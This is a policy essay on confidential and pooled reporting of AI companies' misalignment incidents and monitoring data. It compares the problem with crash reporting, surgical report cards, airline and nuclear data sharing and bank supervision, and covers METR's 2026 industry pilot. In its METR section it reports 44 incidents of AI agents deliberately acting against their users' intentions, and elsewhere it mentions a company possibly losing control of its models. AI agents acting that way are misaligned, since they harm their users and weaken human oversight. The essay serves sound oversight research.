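Tesla has filed about 85% of the industry's reports on driver-assistance systems, covering nearly 4,000 crashes, and has withheld the written account in 99.9% of them (Lambert 2026, *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*). GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withheld almost none, according to the same analysis, published by the trade news site Electrek. Tesla kept filing under public reporting but withheld the part that would best explain what went wrong. In *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Consumer Reports objected that researchers and the public need these accounts, though it accepted that some technical details may deserve protection.

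Tesla's large share does not show that its cars are less safe. NHTSA does not require companies to report how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars travel. It also warns that a maker whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes because it learns of more, while other makers may hear of a crash only if the owner contacts them. A carmaker worried about how it looks in the published data would therefore have a reason not to install equipment that transmits more data. There is no evidence that any carmaker has done this, but an AI company choosing its monitors has the same incentive.

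Even when a public reporting mandate carries penalties, someone has to check that companies comply. In September 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla to explain more than 100 crash reports that appeared to have arrived months late. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) also covered crashes that customers had allegedly told Tesla about but that Tesla had not reported. The letter mentioned faulty communications equipment in some cars as a possible cause. It opened an investigation but did not conclude that Tesla had hidden anything. NHTSA could ask these questions partly because others can check the date of a crash against the date of the report.

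### When companies change the cases

Surgeons cannot easily hide a death, but they can avoid operating on patients who are likely to die. New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery in December 1990 and each surgeon's in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons often know things about a patient's condition that databases don't record.

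*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) tested whether these "report cards" changed whom surgeons treated. It compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states, using national records of elderly patients from 1987 to 1994. It measured how ill patients were by how much hospital care each had received in the previous year.

The study compared bypass patients with heart attack patients. Most bypass operations are planned, so a surgeon can decline a risky case. A heart attack is an emergency, so publication should not affect who arrives at a hospital with one. After publication began, bypass patients in the two states became about 4% to 5% less ill on average, relative to those in the other states. Heart attack patients did not become less ill, which suggests that surgeons or hospitals were selecting healthier people for bypass surgery.

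Publication had some benefits. Sicker heart attack patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which may have been better able to treat them. Surgeons also performed more bypasses on healthier patients, whose health improved slightly. But the share of sicker heart attack patients who returned to hospital with heart failure within a year rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. Hospital spending also rose. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards made patients and society worse off, at least in the short run.

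Dranove and colleagues criticized studies that had found New York's report cards dramatically improved care, because those studies counted only patients who had surgery. If surgeons turn away the sickest patients, the death rate after surgery can fall even though more heart patients die. In an earlier survey, 63% of cardiac surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

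*Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012), a post on the Healthcare Economist blog, concluded that report cards improve quality and affect patient selection only when they are public. This is plausible, since a confidential score cannot drive patients away. But the study by Dranove and colleagues cannot establish this conclusion alone, because it did not compare the published cards with confidential ones.

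An AI company could respond to a published incident rate in a similar way, by giving its agents easier tasks or adding millions of trivial ones to the total. If there were 60 incidents in two million tasks, the rate would be 30 per million, and adding two million harmless tasks would cut it to 15 without preventing any incidents. Keeping agents away from a risky task may make the public safer, though, whereas a patient whom every surgeon refuses may die.

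### Why silence is not always bad news

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published versions of an economic theory suggesting that companies would reveal everything without a mandate. Both assume that buyers know a seller has information about its product, and that the seller can prove what it discloses. A seller with good news therefore has reason to disclose it, and buyers conclude that a silent seller is hiding bad news.

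Suppose five companies have 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 incidents per million tasks. If none publishes its rate, customers assume each has the average rate, 30, so the two companies with lower rates publish. Customers now assume an average of 40 for the other three, so the company with 30 publishes. The average for the last two is 45, so the company with 40 publishes. Customers can then work out that the remaining company has 50.

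This works only if publishing has no downside for the company. Suppose publishing harms a company as much as having 12 more incidents per million would, because it reveals trade secrets or attracts lawsuits. The company with 10 still publishes, which raises the silent group's average enough that the company with 20 publishes too. The other three average 40. The company with 30 would gain 10 by publishing but lose 12, so it stays silent, and so do the two worse ones.

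Tesla's robotaxis, which are separate from its driver-assistance systems, do not fit the theory well. In May 2026 Tesla released its written accounts of all 17 robotaxi crashes it had reported, after withholding them for most of a year. Most of the crashes were not the automated system's fault, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*, so Tesla had let the public suspect the worst when its news was mostly good. Less favorably for Tesla, Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reported that at least two of the crashes happened while a remote operator was driving.

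The theory also assumes that the audience knows when a company is holding something back. Doctors who looked up staplers in the FDA's public database did not know that a second, hidden database existed. They therefore could not treat the missing reports as a warning, and might reasonably have taken the low count as a sign that the staplers were safe.

The other assumptions also fail for misalignment incidents. An AI company that reports nothing may not know of its own incidents. OpenAI, for example, did not learn of several incidents from June 2026 until months later. When a company publishes a count, outsiders usually cannot check it against the logs, so a careless company can claim the same low number as a careful one. Customers also don't know which numbers are good, since a higher count may only mean that a company has better monitors.

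## Can a third party pool companies' data without exposing any of them?

A company that fears being judged by its incident count might still give the figure to a third party if outsiders would see only a pooled total. Dozens of American airlines share safety data in this way. But the frontier AI industry is much smaller. If only four companies contribute, each can subtract its own figure from the total and learn a good deal about the other three.

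### From definitions to publication

The companies and the third party first have to agree on what to count, which is still a large task for AI. Chan and colleagues list defining AI subversion incidents and building the means to detect them as remaining work. Companies would also need a common way to sort their compute by activity. CSET warned that data on how companies use AI internally may be hard to collect consistently.

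Companies have little reason to start measuring and sharing how much of their research is automated on their own. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, calls this a collective action problem because a company that does so while its rivals do not may lose out to them or attract regulators. The report recommends that companies standardise their internal monitoring now, in formats they could share later if coordination became necessary.

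Once the body has definitions, it signs a contract with each company. The contract sets out which records the company will supply, who may read them, what the body may publish and what happens if the company withdraws. The companies then submit figures for the same period.

Next, the body checks the figures. Suppose four companies report 70, 20, 6 and 4 incidents for one quarter. The body might read a sample of records from each and find that the company reporting 4 counted only the cases that reached senior managers. It would ask for a recount before adding up the figures. Without this check, the published total would combine counts based on different definitions.

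Finally, the body pools the figures, shows the companies a draft and publishes the result. Depending on the contract, the companies may be able to correct errors, delete facts about themselves or veto the whole publication.

Researchers have proposed several kinds of body that could pool companies' data. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks information and incident sharing second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness among its priorities. Its options include an industry consortium, a government-run forum, and an information sharing and analysis centre, through which companies in one sector exchange warnings. Any of them could cover near misses as well as incidents.

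*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that insurers could do the pooling, combining AI companies' detailed records with their own claims data. But it acknowledges that insurers have tended to keep data to themselves when it might help them set prices in a new market. A non-profit has no such motive, and METR, a non-profit evaluator, is the only body to have pooled internal information from frontier AI companies on any scale.

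### METR's pilot

METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a plan to assess each company as a whole, rather than one model at a time, and combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised METR on structuring the pilot and negotiating the agreements.

The pilot covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and their raw chain of thought, the working text that a model produces before it answers. The companies also described how they used and monitored AI, and shared non-public information about what the models could do and how fast the technology was progressing.

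METR could test the models itself, but it relied on the companies' own statements for much of the rest, including how they had set up their monitoring. Anthropic's monitoring was an exception, because a METR researcher spent three weeks testing it from inside the company. An Anthropic employee had started that work as a separate project, and METR used the findings in the pilot. OpenAI's monitoring had a similar test, but METR's *Updates* page dates the report on it to October, five months after the pilot's results came out.

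METR published the industry report on 19 May, 64 days after the assessment period ended. It had first written its private reports and gotten the companies' approval for the non-public facts it wanted to use. The companies had no right to approve the industry report itself, although some earlier arrangements had required METR to submit its evaluation reports to the company for approval. As a courtesy, METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication, and it made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

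The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the incidents came from public documents such as system cards, companies' private reports, and METR's own tests. Incidents from system cards were already linked to a named company, but a company that had reported an incident privately could ask METR to omit its name or the whole incident.

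Like OpenAI's published reports, the 44 incidents are examples and cannot serve as a metric, because an incident that a company chose to mention had a very different chance of being included from one that METR provoked in a test. METR pooled mostly evidence, which it used to reach a judgement about the industry. It has since urged companies to log incidents systematically, which they would have to do before anyone could produce a meaningful total.

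METR acknowledged that any company could withdraw, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its non-public information, and that METR would not reveal that it had left. Readers therefore cannot know whether another company started the pilot and dropped out. A company with a bad record has the most to gain from leaving. If the company with 70 incidents in the example above withdrew, the total would fall from 100 to 30, and the industry would look much safer.

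When a company removed or anonymised information, METR told readers only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting details were removed without readers knowing. METR also admitted that it seldom pushed back on deletions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment.

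METR said it showed this restraint because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. It relies on them mainly for access. METR states on its *Featured Research* page that it takes no payment for this work, though companies let it use their models for free. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, and it can look for other donors if it needs them. But only Google can give it access to Google's internal models.

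Pooling does seem to have reduced how much METR had to leave out. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing else important to its conclusions. It could not give the same assurance in November 2026 about a report on Anthropic alone. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported that Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quoted METR as acknowledging that the redactions included some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. METR's two reports covered different subjects, so the comparison is rough. But an audit of a single named company cannot protect a sensitive fact by leaving out the company's name, so it can only delete the fact.

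### The body as a target

An organization that holds several companies' secrets is attractive to thieves. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. METR staff refer to an unreleased model by an animal codename, even in conversations where everyone knows which company made it, and only the researchers working on an evaluation can see the model's outputs.

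METR had two security incidents during the pilot or shortly before publication, both described in *Update on Security at METR* (2026). In March, attackers stole a credential for publicly available models and used about $600,000 worth of computing that a developer had given METR for free. In May, attackers probed METR's systems while a database containing some output from sensitive models was accidentally open to outsiders. METR learned of that flaw from an independent researcher.

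METR believes that nobody took sensitive information in either case. It puts companies' internal incidents in the most sensitive of its four classes of data, and it has no evidence that attackers reached that class. It told the affected developer about the March theft at the time but told the public only on 31 August, after several companies had read a draft and METR had made minor wording changes. The public therefore learned of one near miss after about four months and the other after more than five. Several of the AI companies' own incidents took as long to become public.

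### Airlines and nuclear plants

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, launched the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) with the airlines in 2007 to pool their safety data. More than 40 airlines have taken part. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, holds the data. Airlines supply recordings of speed, altitude and other readings from their flights, along with safety reports from their staff. These reports resemble those pilots send to NASA, but in ASIAS analysts can compare them with the flight recordings.

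MITRE removes identifying details and searches the combined data for patterns. One airline might get two unexplained terrain warnings a year near a particular airport and dismiss them. If 30 airlines each get two, the 60 warnings may show that the approach route passes too close to a hill. An airline can also compare its rate of a hazard with the industry's, but it cannot see a named competitor's rate.

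The programme's rules prevent the FAA from using the data to punish airlines. Government and industry representatives govern ASIAS together and decide what it studies. This protection also means that the FAA's own inspectors can make little use of the data. In 2013 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that their access remained limited. The inspectors have other sources of information, since the FAA licenses airlines and can examine them directly.

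ASIAS is voluntary, but compulsory reports can be anonymized too. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security incidents involving AI agents, cites European aviation law, which has both mandatory and voluntary reporting and requires identities to be removed from both kinds of report.

The American nuclear industry chose a different form of secrecy. Its companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and specialists from other plants visits each plant, watches people work, examines records and grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. INPO gives the report to the plant's owner but does not make it public.

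INPO also collects accounts of unusual events and sends the lessons to every member, so a fault at one plant can prompt checks at all the others. But it does not hide poor performers from the rest of the industry. It has told chief executives at private meetings how their plants compare, and the industry's mutual insurer considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. Executives have good reason to press a badly run competitor to improve, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

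Private pressure had limits at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. INPO criticised the plant's management for years without getting the changes it wanted. The owner acted only after the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down in 1987, having learned that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board bluntly that the company's management had failed, and the company's leaders left the following year.

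INPO has also shared some of its reports with the commission on condition that they stay confidential. A public interest group sued to obtain them, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission could withhold them. A pooling body for AI could therefore expect some legal protection for material it voluntarily gave to a US agency.

Both precedents, ASIAS and INPO, have advantages that AI lacks. Airliners carry standard recorders and reactors have standard instruments, while each AI company designs its own logs. ASIAS and INPO also operate alongside regulators that can ground an airline or close a plant, and they pool data from far more than four members.

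### Four companies and one total

In the example above, the body publishes a total of 100 and keeps the four counts secret. Each company knows its own count, so it can work out the most any single rival could have had.

| Company's own count | What the other three had together | Most that one rival could have had |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 | 30 |
| 20 | 80 | 80 |
| 6 | 94 | 94 |
| 4 | 96 | 96 |

The company with 20 incidents can set the tightest upper limit on the largest company's count. It knows that no rival had more than 80 incidents, and the largest company actually had 70, so the limit is only 14.3% too high.

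Statistical offices have the same problem when they publish figures for an industry that a few firms dominate. One of their tests is the p% rule. It permits publication of a total only if the second-largest contributor cannot work out an upper limit for the largest that is within p% of the truth. In symbols,

total − largest − second largest ≥ (p ÷ 100) × largest

Here the left side is 100 − 70 − 20, or 10. If p is 15, the right side is 10.5, so the total fails and the office would withhold it. If p is 10, the right side is 7 and the total passes. Offices choose p by judging how close a guess has to be to do harm, and they usually keep p secret so that nobody can use it to narrow the range further.

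The problem comes from the uneven split as well as the small number of companies. If all four had 25 incidents, the total would still be 100, but each could conclude only that no rival had more than 75, three times the true number. Publishing less often does not help if the split stays the same. Over four such quarters the counts would be 280, 80, 24 and 16, and the second company's upper limit on the largest company's count would again be 14.3% too high.

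The rule also assumes that each company works alone and knows only its own count and the total. If the companies with 20 and 6 incidents shared their counts, they would know that the largest had at most 74, which is less than 6% too high. If three companies shared their counts, they could calculate the fourth's exactly. Even a company working alone may know roughly how little its smaller rivals use their agents. If the company with 20 guessed that the two smallest had about 10 incidents between them, it would estimate 70 for the largest.

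How much this matters depends on the metric. A rival gains little from knowing a company's incident count to within 14%, but it could learn something about the company's strategy from an equally precise figure for the compute used by internal agents.

A breakdown of the total exposes more than the total alone. *Beyond Predictable Paths* explains that categories have to be fine enough to separate incidents that differ, but a rare combination of categories can identify the company. If the body divided 100 incidents among five types and four levels of severity, the 20 groups would average five incidents each, and some would contain incidents from only one company. This breakdown would be much more useful than the total to both researchers and competitors.

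### Companies that join, leave or speak for themselves

Publishing a revised total can expose a company that the original total protected. Organizations that pool data often restate old totals when their membership changes, so that readers can compare the same set of companies over time. If only one company has joined or left, anyone can subtract one version from the other to find that company's figure.

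| What happens | Figures now public | What people can work out |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth company joins, and the body adds it to last quarter's total | 100 and 112 | The newcomer had 12 |
| The company with 6 leaves, and the body removes it from last quarter's total | 100 and 94 | The company that left had 6 |
| The company with 70 publishes its own count | 100 and 70 | The other three had 30, and the company with 20 knows that the last two had 10 between them |
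| The companies with 70 and 20 both publish | 100, 70 and 20 | The last two had 10, so each knows the other's count exactly |

If the body never restates old totals, the first two calculations give only estimates, because the other companies' counts also change from quarter to quarter. The estimates could still be good if those counts are fairly stable.

In the last two rows, a company that wants to be open can't publish its own count without exposing rivals that agreed to disclose only a total. The body could ask members not to publish their own figures, but that would suppress public disclosure to protect a pool meant to inform the public.

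A court case could have the same effect without any company's consent. If a pooled total had included the more than 80 cases in California's complaint against OpenAI, readers could have subtracted them. California's anonymised annual report on critical incidents may have the same problem if only a few companies file.

Denials can also reveal confidential information. METR's confidentiality policy warns staff not to confirm that METR lacks access to something, because listeners could use the answer to rule out possibilities. If a body pooling data from four companies denied that an anonymous incident came from one of them, three candidates would remain, and two more denials would identify the source.

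### Adding noise

The best-known mathematical remedy is differential privacy. The third party adds a random number to the total before publishing it, so that any result is almost as likely with one company's data as without it. The privacy parameter, ε (epsilon), limits how much the two probabilities can differ. At ε = 1, including one company's data can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most about 2.7.

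A common method draws the random number from a Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero and has a sharp peak. Its spread depends on a number called the scale:

scale = largest count a company could contribute ÷ ε

To hide a whole company with up to 70 incidents at ε = 1, the noise scale has to be 70. The standard deviation of the noise is then 70 times the square root of 2, or about 99, nearly as large as the true total of 100. The published figure would be off by 49 or more about half the time and below zero about 12% of the time. A reader could not tell a quarter with 100 incidents from one with 50 or 150.

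The body could add less noise by accepting weaker privacy. At ε = 10, the standard deviation falls to about 10, which would leave the total usable. But one company's data could then change the odds of a result by a factor of about 22,000, so the privacy guarantee would be very weak.

Repeated publication requires more noise, because readers can average it out over time. Under the simplest accounting, a body that wanted to keep ε at 1 across a year of quarterly totals would need noise with a scale of 280 each quarter, or a standard deviation of almost 400. It would also have to fix the maximum count in advance, because if it took the maximum from the data, the amount of noise would reveal the largest company's count.

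The same noise would distort the total for a large pool very little. If 400 companies averaged 25 incidents each, the total would be 10,000, and the noise's standard deviation of 99 would be about 1% of it. Differential privacy hides each contributor among many others, but there are few frontier AI companies.

### Rounding and rates

Simpler methods give up the mathematical guarantee but may work better with four companies. If the body rounded the total to the nearest 10, a published 100 could mean anything from 95 to 104. The company with 20 would then know only that no rival had more than 84, which is 20% above the true figure. That would meet a 15% standard while readers lost almost no information, although a company could still guess accurately.

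The body could also publish a rate without the number of tasks behind it. Suppose the four companies' agents ran four million tasks and had 100 incidents, a pooled rate of 25 per million. One company had 20 of those incidents in one million tasks but does not know how many tasks its rivals ran. If it guesses that they ran between two and four million combined, it can only infer that they had between 55 and 105 incidents. If the body published the total of 100 incidents instead, the company could subtract its own 20 and learn that its rivals had exactly 80.

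This protection weakens if companies publish their task numbers elsewhere, or if outsiders can estimate them well from spending on compute.

METR's pilot relied on a third approach, publishing conclusions in words. Nobody can subtract one company's data from a judgement about the industry. But readers cannot check the judgement against figures, and next year's assessors may struggle to tell how much has changed.

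### Computing on encrypted figures

A third party can pool companies' figures without seeing them. In 2020, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported on a system called SCRAM (Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement). It let companies combine data on cyberattacks and losses without showing the data to one another or to MIT.

The companies in such a scheme jointly create an encryption key. Each encrypts its own figures and sends them to a central computer, which can add them up without decrypting them. The total is also encrypted, and the companies have to cooperate to decrypt it. No single participant can read another's figures.

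In a pilot with six large companies, SCRAM measured how widely they had adopted 171 security measures and linked losses from 49 incidents to the measures that had failed. Companies rarely tell outsiders what an attack has cost them, so they might well have refused to give this information in an ordinary survey.

For AI companies, a system like SCRAM would remove the store of secrets that makes a body such as METR a target. But encrypting the inputs would not limit what companies could infer from the total. If four companies encrypted counts of 70, 20, 6 and 4, they would unlock a total of 100, and the company with 20 could still subtract its own count to learn that the other three had 80 between them.

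The computer could apply the p% rule to the encrypted figures and release the total only if it passed. But even a refusal would suggest to the companies that one of them accounted for most of the incidents, and the company with 20 would know that it was not the one.

Encryption also makes checking harder. METR can read a company's records and ask why a case is missing, but a computer adding encrypted numbers can't detect that a company has submitted a false one. An auditor could examine each company's logs before the company encrypted its figures, but this would expose sensitive records to someone outside the company. No single auditor would need to see the records of all four companies, though.

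### What a total leaves out

A total of 100 incidents could come from four companies with 25 each or from one with 97 and three with one each. The first case might call for an industry-wide rule and the second for an urgent visit to one company, but a legislator who sees only the total cannot tell which case it is.

Pooling also weakens the incentive to improve. If the company with 20 incidents halved its count, the published total would fall from 100 to 90, and all four companies would share the credit, including the one with 70 incidents, even if it had done nothing. INPO addresses this by grading each plant and telling its peers the grade, and ASIAS lets an airline compare itself with the industry. An AI body could likewise tell each company privately how its rate compared with the average. But with only four members, each comparison would also help a company work out the others' figures.

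A pooled rate can rise even when every company's own rate falls. Suppose one company has 10 incidents per million tasks and another has 40, and each runs one million tasks. The pooled rate is 25. In the next quarter both cut their rates by 10%, to 9 and 36, but the second company now runs four million tasks, so the pooled rate rises to about 31. The body could instead publish the average change in the companies' own rates, which would correctly show a 10% fall, but this would not show that total incidents had risen from 50 to 153.

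Totals are better suited to questions about the whole industry, such as how far AI has taken over AI research. Chan and colleagues suggest that the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given test score could also be an industry-wide figure. If the compute needed fell much faster than before, governments would have reason to look more closely, whichever company was responsible.

The pooling body would often know which company that was. If it had read the records behind the 70 incidents, it might have good reason to think that one company was losing control of its models, but its contract would allow it to publish only the total. The companies could agree in advance to let it warn a government in such a case. Each company would then have to decide what to show a body that might report it.

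## How does confidential bank supervision work, and how well?

Bank supervisors can make a badly run bank change, whereas an independent body can usually only warn a company. Supervisors read a bank's internal records, grade the bank in private and order it to fix what is wrong. In the United States, the bank itself may not publish what they found.

### Returns, examiners and grades

Every US bank files a quarterly report on its balance sheet, income, derivatives and off-balance-sheet items, as the Philadelphia Fed's *Should Regulators Reveal Information About Banks* explains. Banks follow common accounting rules in these reports, so a supervisor can compare one bank's bad loans with another's.

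Supervisors can learn little from the returns about whether managers understand their bank's risks, so they also send examiners. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, appoints a dedicated team for each large bank it supervises. The team meets managers regularly and reads internal risk reports. It also takes part in "horizontal" examinations, in which examiners ask several banks the same questions and compare the answers.

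Examiners summarise their judgement in a rating called CAMELS, named after its six components. According to Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026), federal agencies rate more than 8,500 banks, savings associations and credit unions this way. Grades run from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient). The table's last two columns show the grades of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a California bank that served technology companies and failed in March 2023.

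| Component | What examiners assess | SVB, May 2021 | SVB, August 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital adequacy | Whether the owners' money could absorb likely losses | 2 | 2 |
| Asset quality | Whether borrowers will repay | 2 | 2 |
| Management | Whether directors and executives understand and control the risks | 2 | 3 |
| Earnings | Whether profits are sufficient and likely to last | 2 | 2 |
| Liquidity | Whether the bank could pay depositors who wanted their money back | 1 | 2 |
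| Sensitivity to market risk | How much a change in interest rates or prices would hurt | 2 | 2 |
| Overall | | 2 | 3 |

Examiners set the overall grade by judgement rather than by averaging the six component grades. SVB's component grades in August 2022 averaged about 2.2, but examiners gave the bank a 3 overall because they had lost confidence in its management. A poor grade can raise a bank's deposit insurance premium and make it harder for the bank to buy others.

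Examiners also send the bank's directors a list of faults that the bank must fix, called "matters requiring attention", or "matters requiring immediate attention" if they are urgent. If the bank does too little, the supervisor can negotiate a private agreement called a memorandum of understanding, and then issue a formal order.

### What the law keeps secret

US regulators class examination reports, grades, private enforcement actions and even a bank's internal documents about them as confidential supervisory information. Mondaq's *FDIC Moves To Modernize Confidential Information Disclosure Rules* describes the rule at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks. A bank generally has to apply in writing and give a good reason before showing this material to an outsider, and the FDIC answers within 20 working days. The public cannot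 obtain the material through a freedom of information request.

In Britain, section 348 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 bars regulators, and anyone who gets information from them, from disclosing confidential information about a firm without consent. Breaking this rule is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. Regulators may share the information with certain other authorities, and they may publish pooled figures if nobody could identify a particular firm from them. A British bank can consent to the release of information that it supplied and that concerns only itself. An American bank's consent is not enough, because the supervisor decides.

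Banks in both countries still publish a lot about their finances, including their capital and main risks. In the United States the quarterly returns are public, and so are the results of the largest banks' annual stress tests, which estimate how much each would lose in a severe recession. Regulators also publish formal enforcement orders, but not memoranda of understanding. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Bank Regulation and Supervision Can Weaken Financial Stability* (2024), US regulators rarely release anything about a bank beyond the returns and the stress tests.

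This can leave shareholders uninformed about serious problems. Advisor Perspectives' *If Only We Knew the Problems Facing America's Banks* (2024) points out that securities law usually requires companies to disclose anything material to investors, while bank regulators treat their findings as secret. In June 2023, 18 large banks had 221 unresolved findings, up from 157 a year earlier, and about half lacked a satisfactory rating. Investors could work out that the banks averaged about 12 findings each, but not which banks had the most.

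Secrecy can also be unfair to banks. A bank that disagrees with its grade can appeal privately but generally cannot challenge it in public, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CAMELS Reform Arrives* (2026) notes.

### The reasons for secrecy

The most distinctive reason for keeping a bank's grade confidential is the fear of a run. Banks lend out most of what depositors give them, so even a healthy bank would struggle if everyone wanted their money at once. A depositor who hears that a bank's grade has fallen may withdraw in case others do. Deposit insurance reduces this danger, but in the United States it normally covers only $250,000 per depositor at each bank.

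The run on Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) showed how quickly depositors can now withdraw their money. On 8 March 2023, SVB announced a $1.8 billion loss and a plan to raise capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after. When Wachovia failed in 2008, it lost about $10 billion in deposits over eight days, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review of SVB.

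Supervisors also want bankers to be frank with them. The OCC (2026), the agency that supervises national banks, argues that effective supervision depends on its exchanges with banks, and that these exchanges need protection. Examination files can also contain customers' loan details and a bank's plans, which competitors would like to see.

Edward Prescott, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, built a model of the argument about frankness in *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks* (Prescott, 2008). He argued that publishing what supervisors find makes that information harder to collect. His reasoning resembles that of the earlier model of company reporting.

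Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank has bad loans and admitting this to an examiner would cost it $3 million in repairs. If the supervisor published the admission, lenders would also charge the bank more, raising the total cost to $12 million. Hiding the loans and getting caught would cost $20 million. If admissions stay confidential, honesty is cheaper on average when the chance of getting caught is above 15%, but publication raises that threshold to 60%. A supervisor with 100 banks that published admissions would therefore have to inspect about 60 of them thoroughly instead of 15.

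Prescott's argument also explains why the law stops banks from publishing good grades. As in Grossman and Milgrom's theory, depositors would take silence as bad news if disclosure were voluntary, so all but the worst banks would announce their grades. In Prescott's analysis, letting banks publish their grades would therefore have the same effect as making supervisors publish them.

Secrecy helps less when the supervisor has other ways to learn the truth or cannot use what banks tell it. In *Disclosure of Stress Test Results* (2015), an economic model from the Philadelphia Fed, a supervisor that keeps results secret gets honest answers only by going easy on banks that admit to problems. Lenders expect this leniency, so they charge banks more. A supervisor that publishes avoids that cost, but spends more on monitoring and sets capital requirements too high. The model predicts that publication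 is better when the supervisor's own estimates are relatively inaccurate. One likely reason is that such a supervisor has little to check banks' answers against, so it would have to be very lenient to get honest ones.

### The case for publication

Publication lets depositors, lenders and shareholders put pressure on a weak bank, and lets outsiders judge the supervisor. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors’ Examination Ratings* (2024) proposes releasing specific parts of the examination grades, partly because outsiders cannot tell whether examinations are timely and thorough. According to the ABA Banking Journal, Thomas Hoenig made a milder proposal when he was vice chairman of the FDIC. He wanted regulators to consider making banks disclose significant findings, and managers could add an explanation and a plan.

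*Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed* (Goldstein and Sapra, 2013) reviews the economic theory and concludes that publishing stress test results is beneficial overall because it makes the financial system more stable. It also identifies several ways publication can do harm.

Publishing stress test results can prevent banks from insuring each other against losses. Suppose ten banks know that one of them will lose $5 billion next month, but nobody knows which. All ten would gain by agreeing to share the loss, at $500 million each. If published stress test results identify the bank before they agree, the other nine have no reason to help it.

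Banks may also improve their results without becoming safer. If a bank learns that the supervisor's model uses a 4% recession default rate for a certain type of loan when the true rate is nearer 8%, it can make more of those loans and still pass. Goldstein and Sapra therefore recommended keeping the models secret while publishing detailed information about each bank's holdings, according to Chicago Booth's *Bank Stress Tests*. Investors could then check whether a bank had arranged its business to suit the test.

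Publishing stress test results can also discourage outsiders from doing their own research. A fund might spend $1 million investigating a bank's property loans if it can profit by trading on what it learns, but not if a stress test is about to reveal the same information. The supervisor then learns less from the bank's share price, which could have warned it of problems it had missed.

Finally, Goldstein and Sapra warned that markets can react too strongly to public news. The best-known version of this argument comes from *Social Value of Public Information* (2002), by Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin. Investors in their model want to estimate the truth, but also want to be close to what other investors think. Everyone can see the public estimate, so it is the best guide to what others think, and investors rely on it more than its accuracy justifies. Each gives it a weight of

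A / (A + B × (1 − r))

where A is the accuracy of the public estimate, B is the accuracy of the investor's own, and r runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the investor cares about matching others. (Accuracy here means one divided by the variance of the error.)

Suppose a bank will lose $10 billion, a supervisor publishes an estimate of $14 billion, and investors' own estimates average $10 billion. Each investor's estimate is uncertain but twice as accurate as the supervisor's. Investors who care only about the truth give the public figure a weight of one third, so their average estimate becomes $11.3 billion. If r is 0.8, the weight rises to 71% and the average to $12.9 billion. Over many such cases with r at 0.8, investors' average squared error would be about 10% larger than if the supervisor had published nothing.

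Lars Svensson narrowed this result in 2006 by showing that, in the same model, publishing always helps if the public estimate is at least as accurate as each investor's own. Supervisors' estimates should often meet this standard, because supervisors see internal records that investors do not. The danger is greater when a supervisor confidently publishes a number based on a poor model.

### The tests of 2009

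In spring 2009, during the financial crisis, US regulators tested the 19 largest bank groups and decided to publish the results for each one. They first gave the results to the banks and asked them to keep quiet. Keith Hennessey, a former economic adviser to President George W. Bush, doubted in *Should bank stress test results be public* (2009) that the results would stay secret for the planned ten days. He thought publication carried a small risk of panic and a much larger chance of better-informed markets.

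The results, published on 7 May, did not cause a panic. They showed that ten of the groups needed about $75 billion more capital in total. By November nine of the ten had raised enough, and the government supplied the rest of what the tenth needed.

Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010), three economists at the New York Fed, studied how share prices reacted to the tests. Investors had largely worked out in advance which banks would fall short, but not by how much. Shares did worse at banks with a larger gap than expected. The tests therefore gave investors new information, and investors distinguished between banks instead of fleeing all of them.

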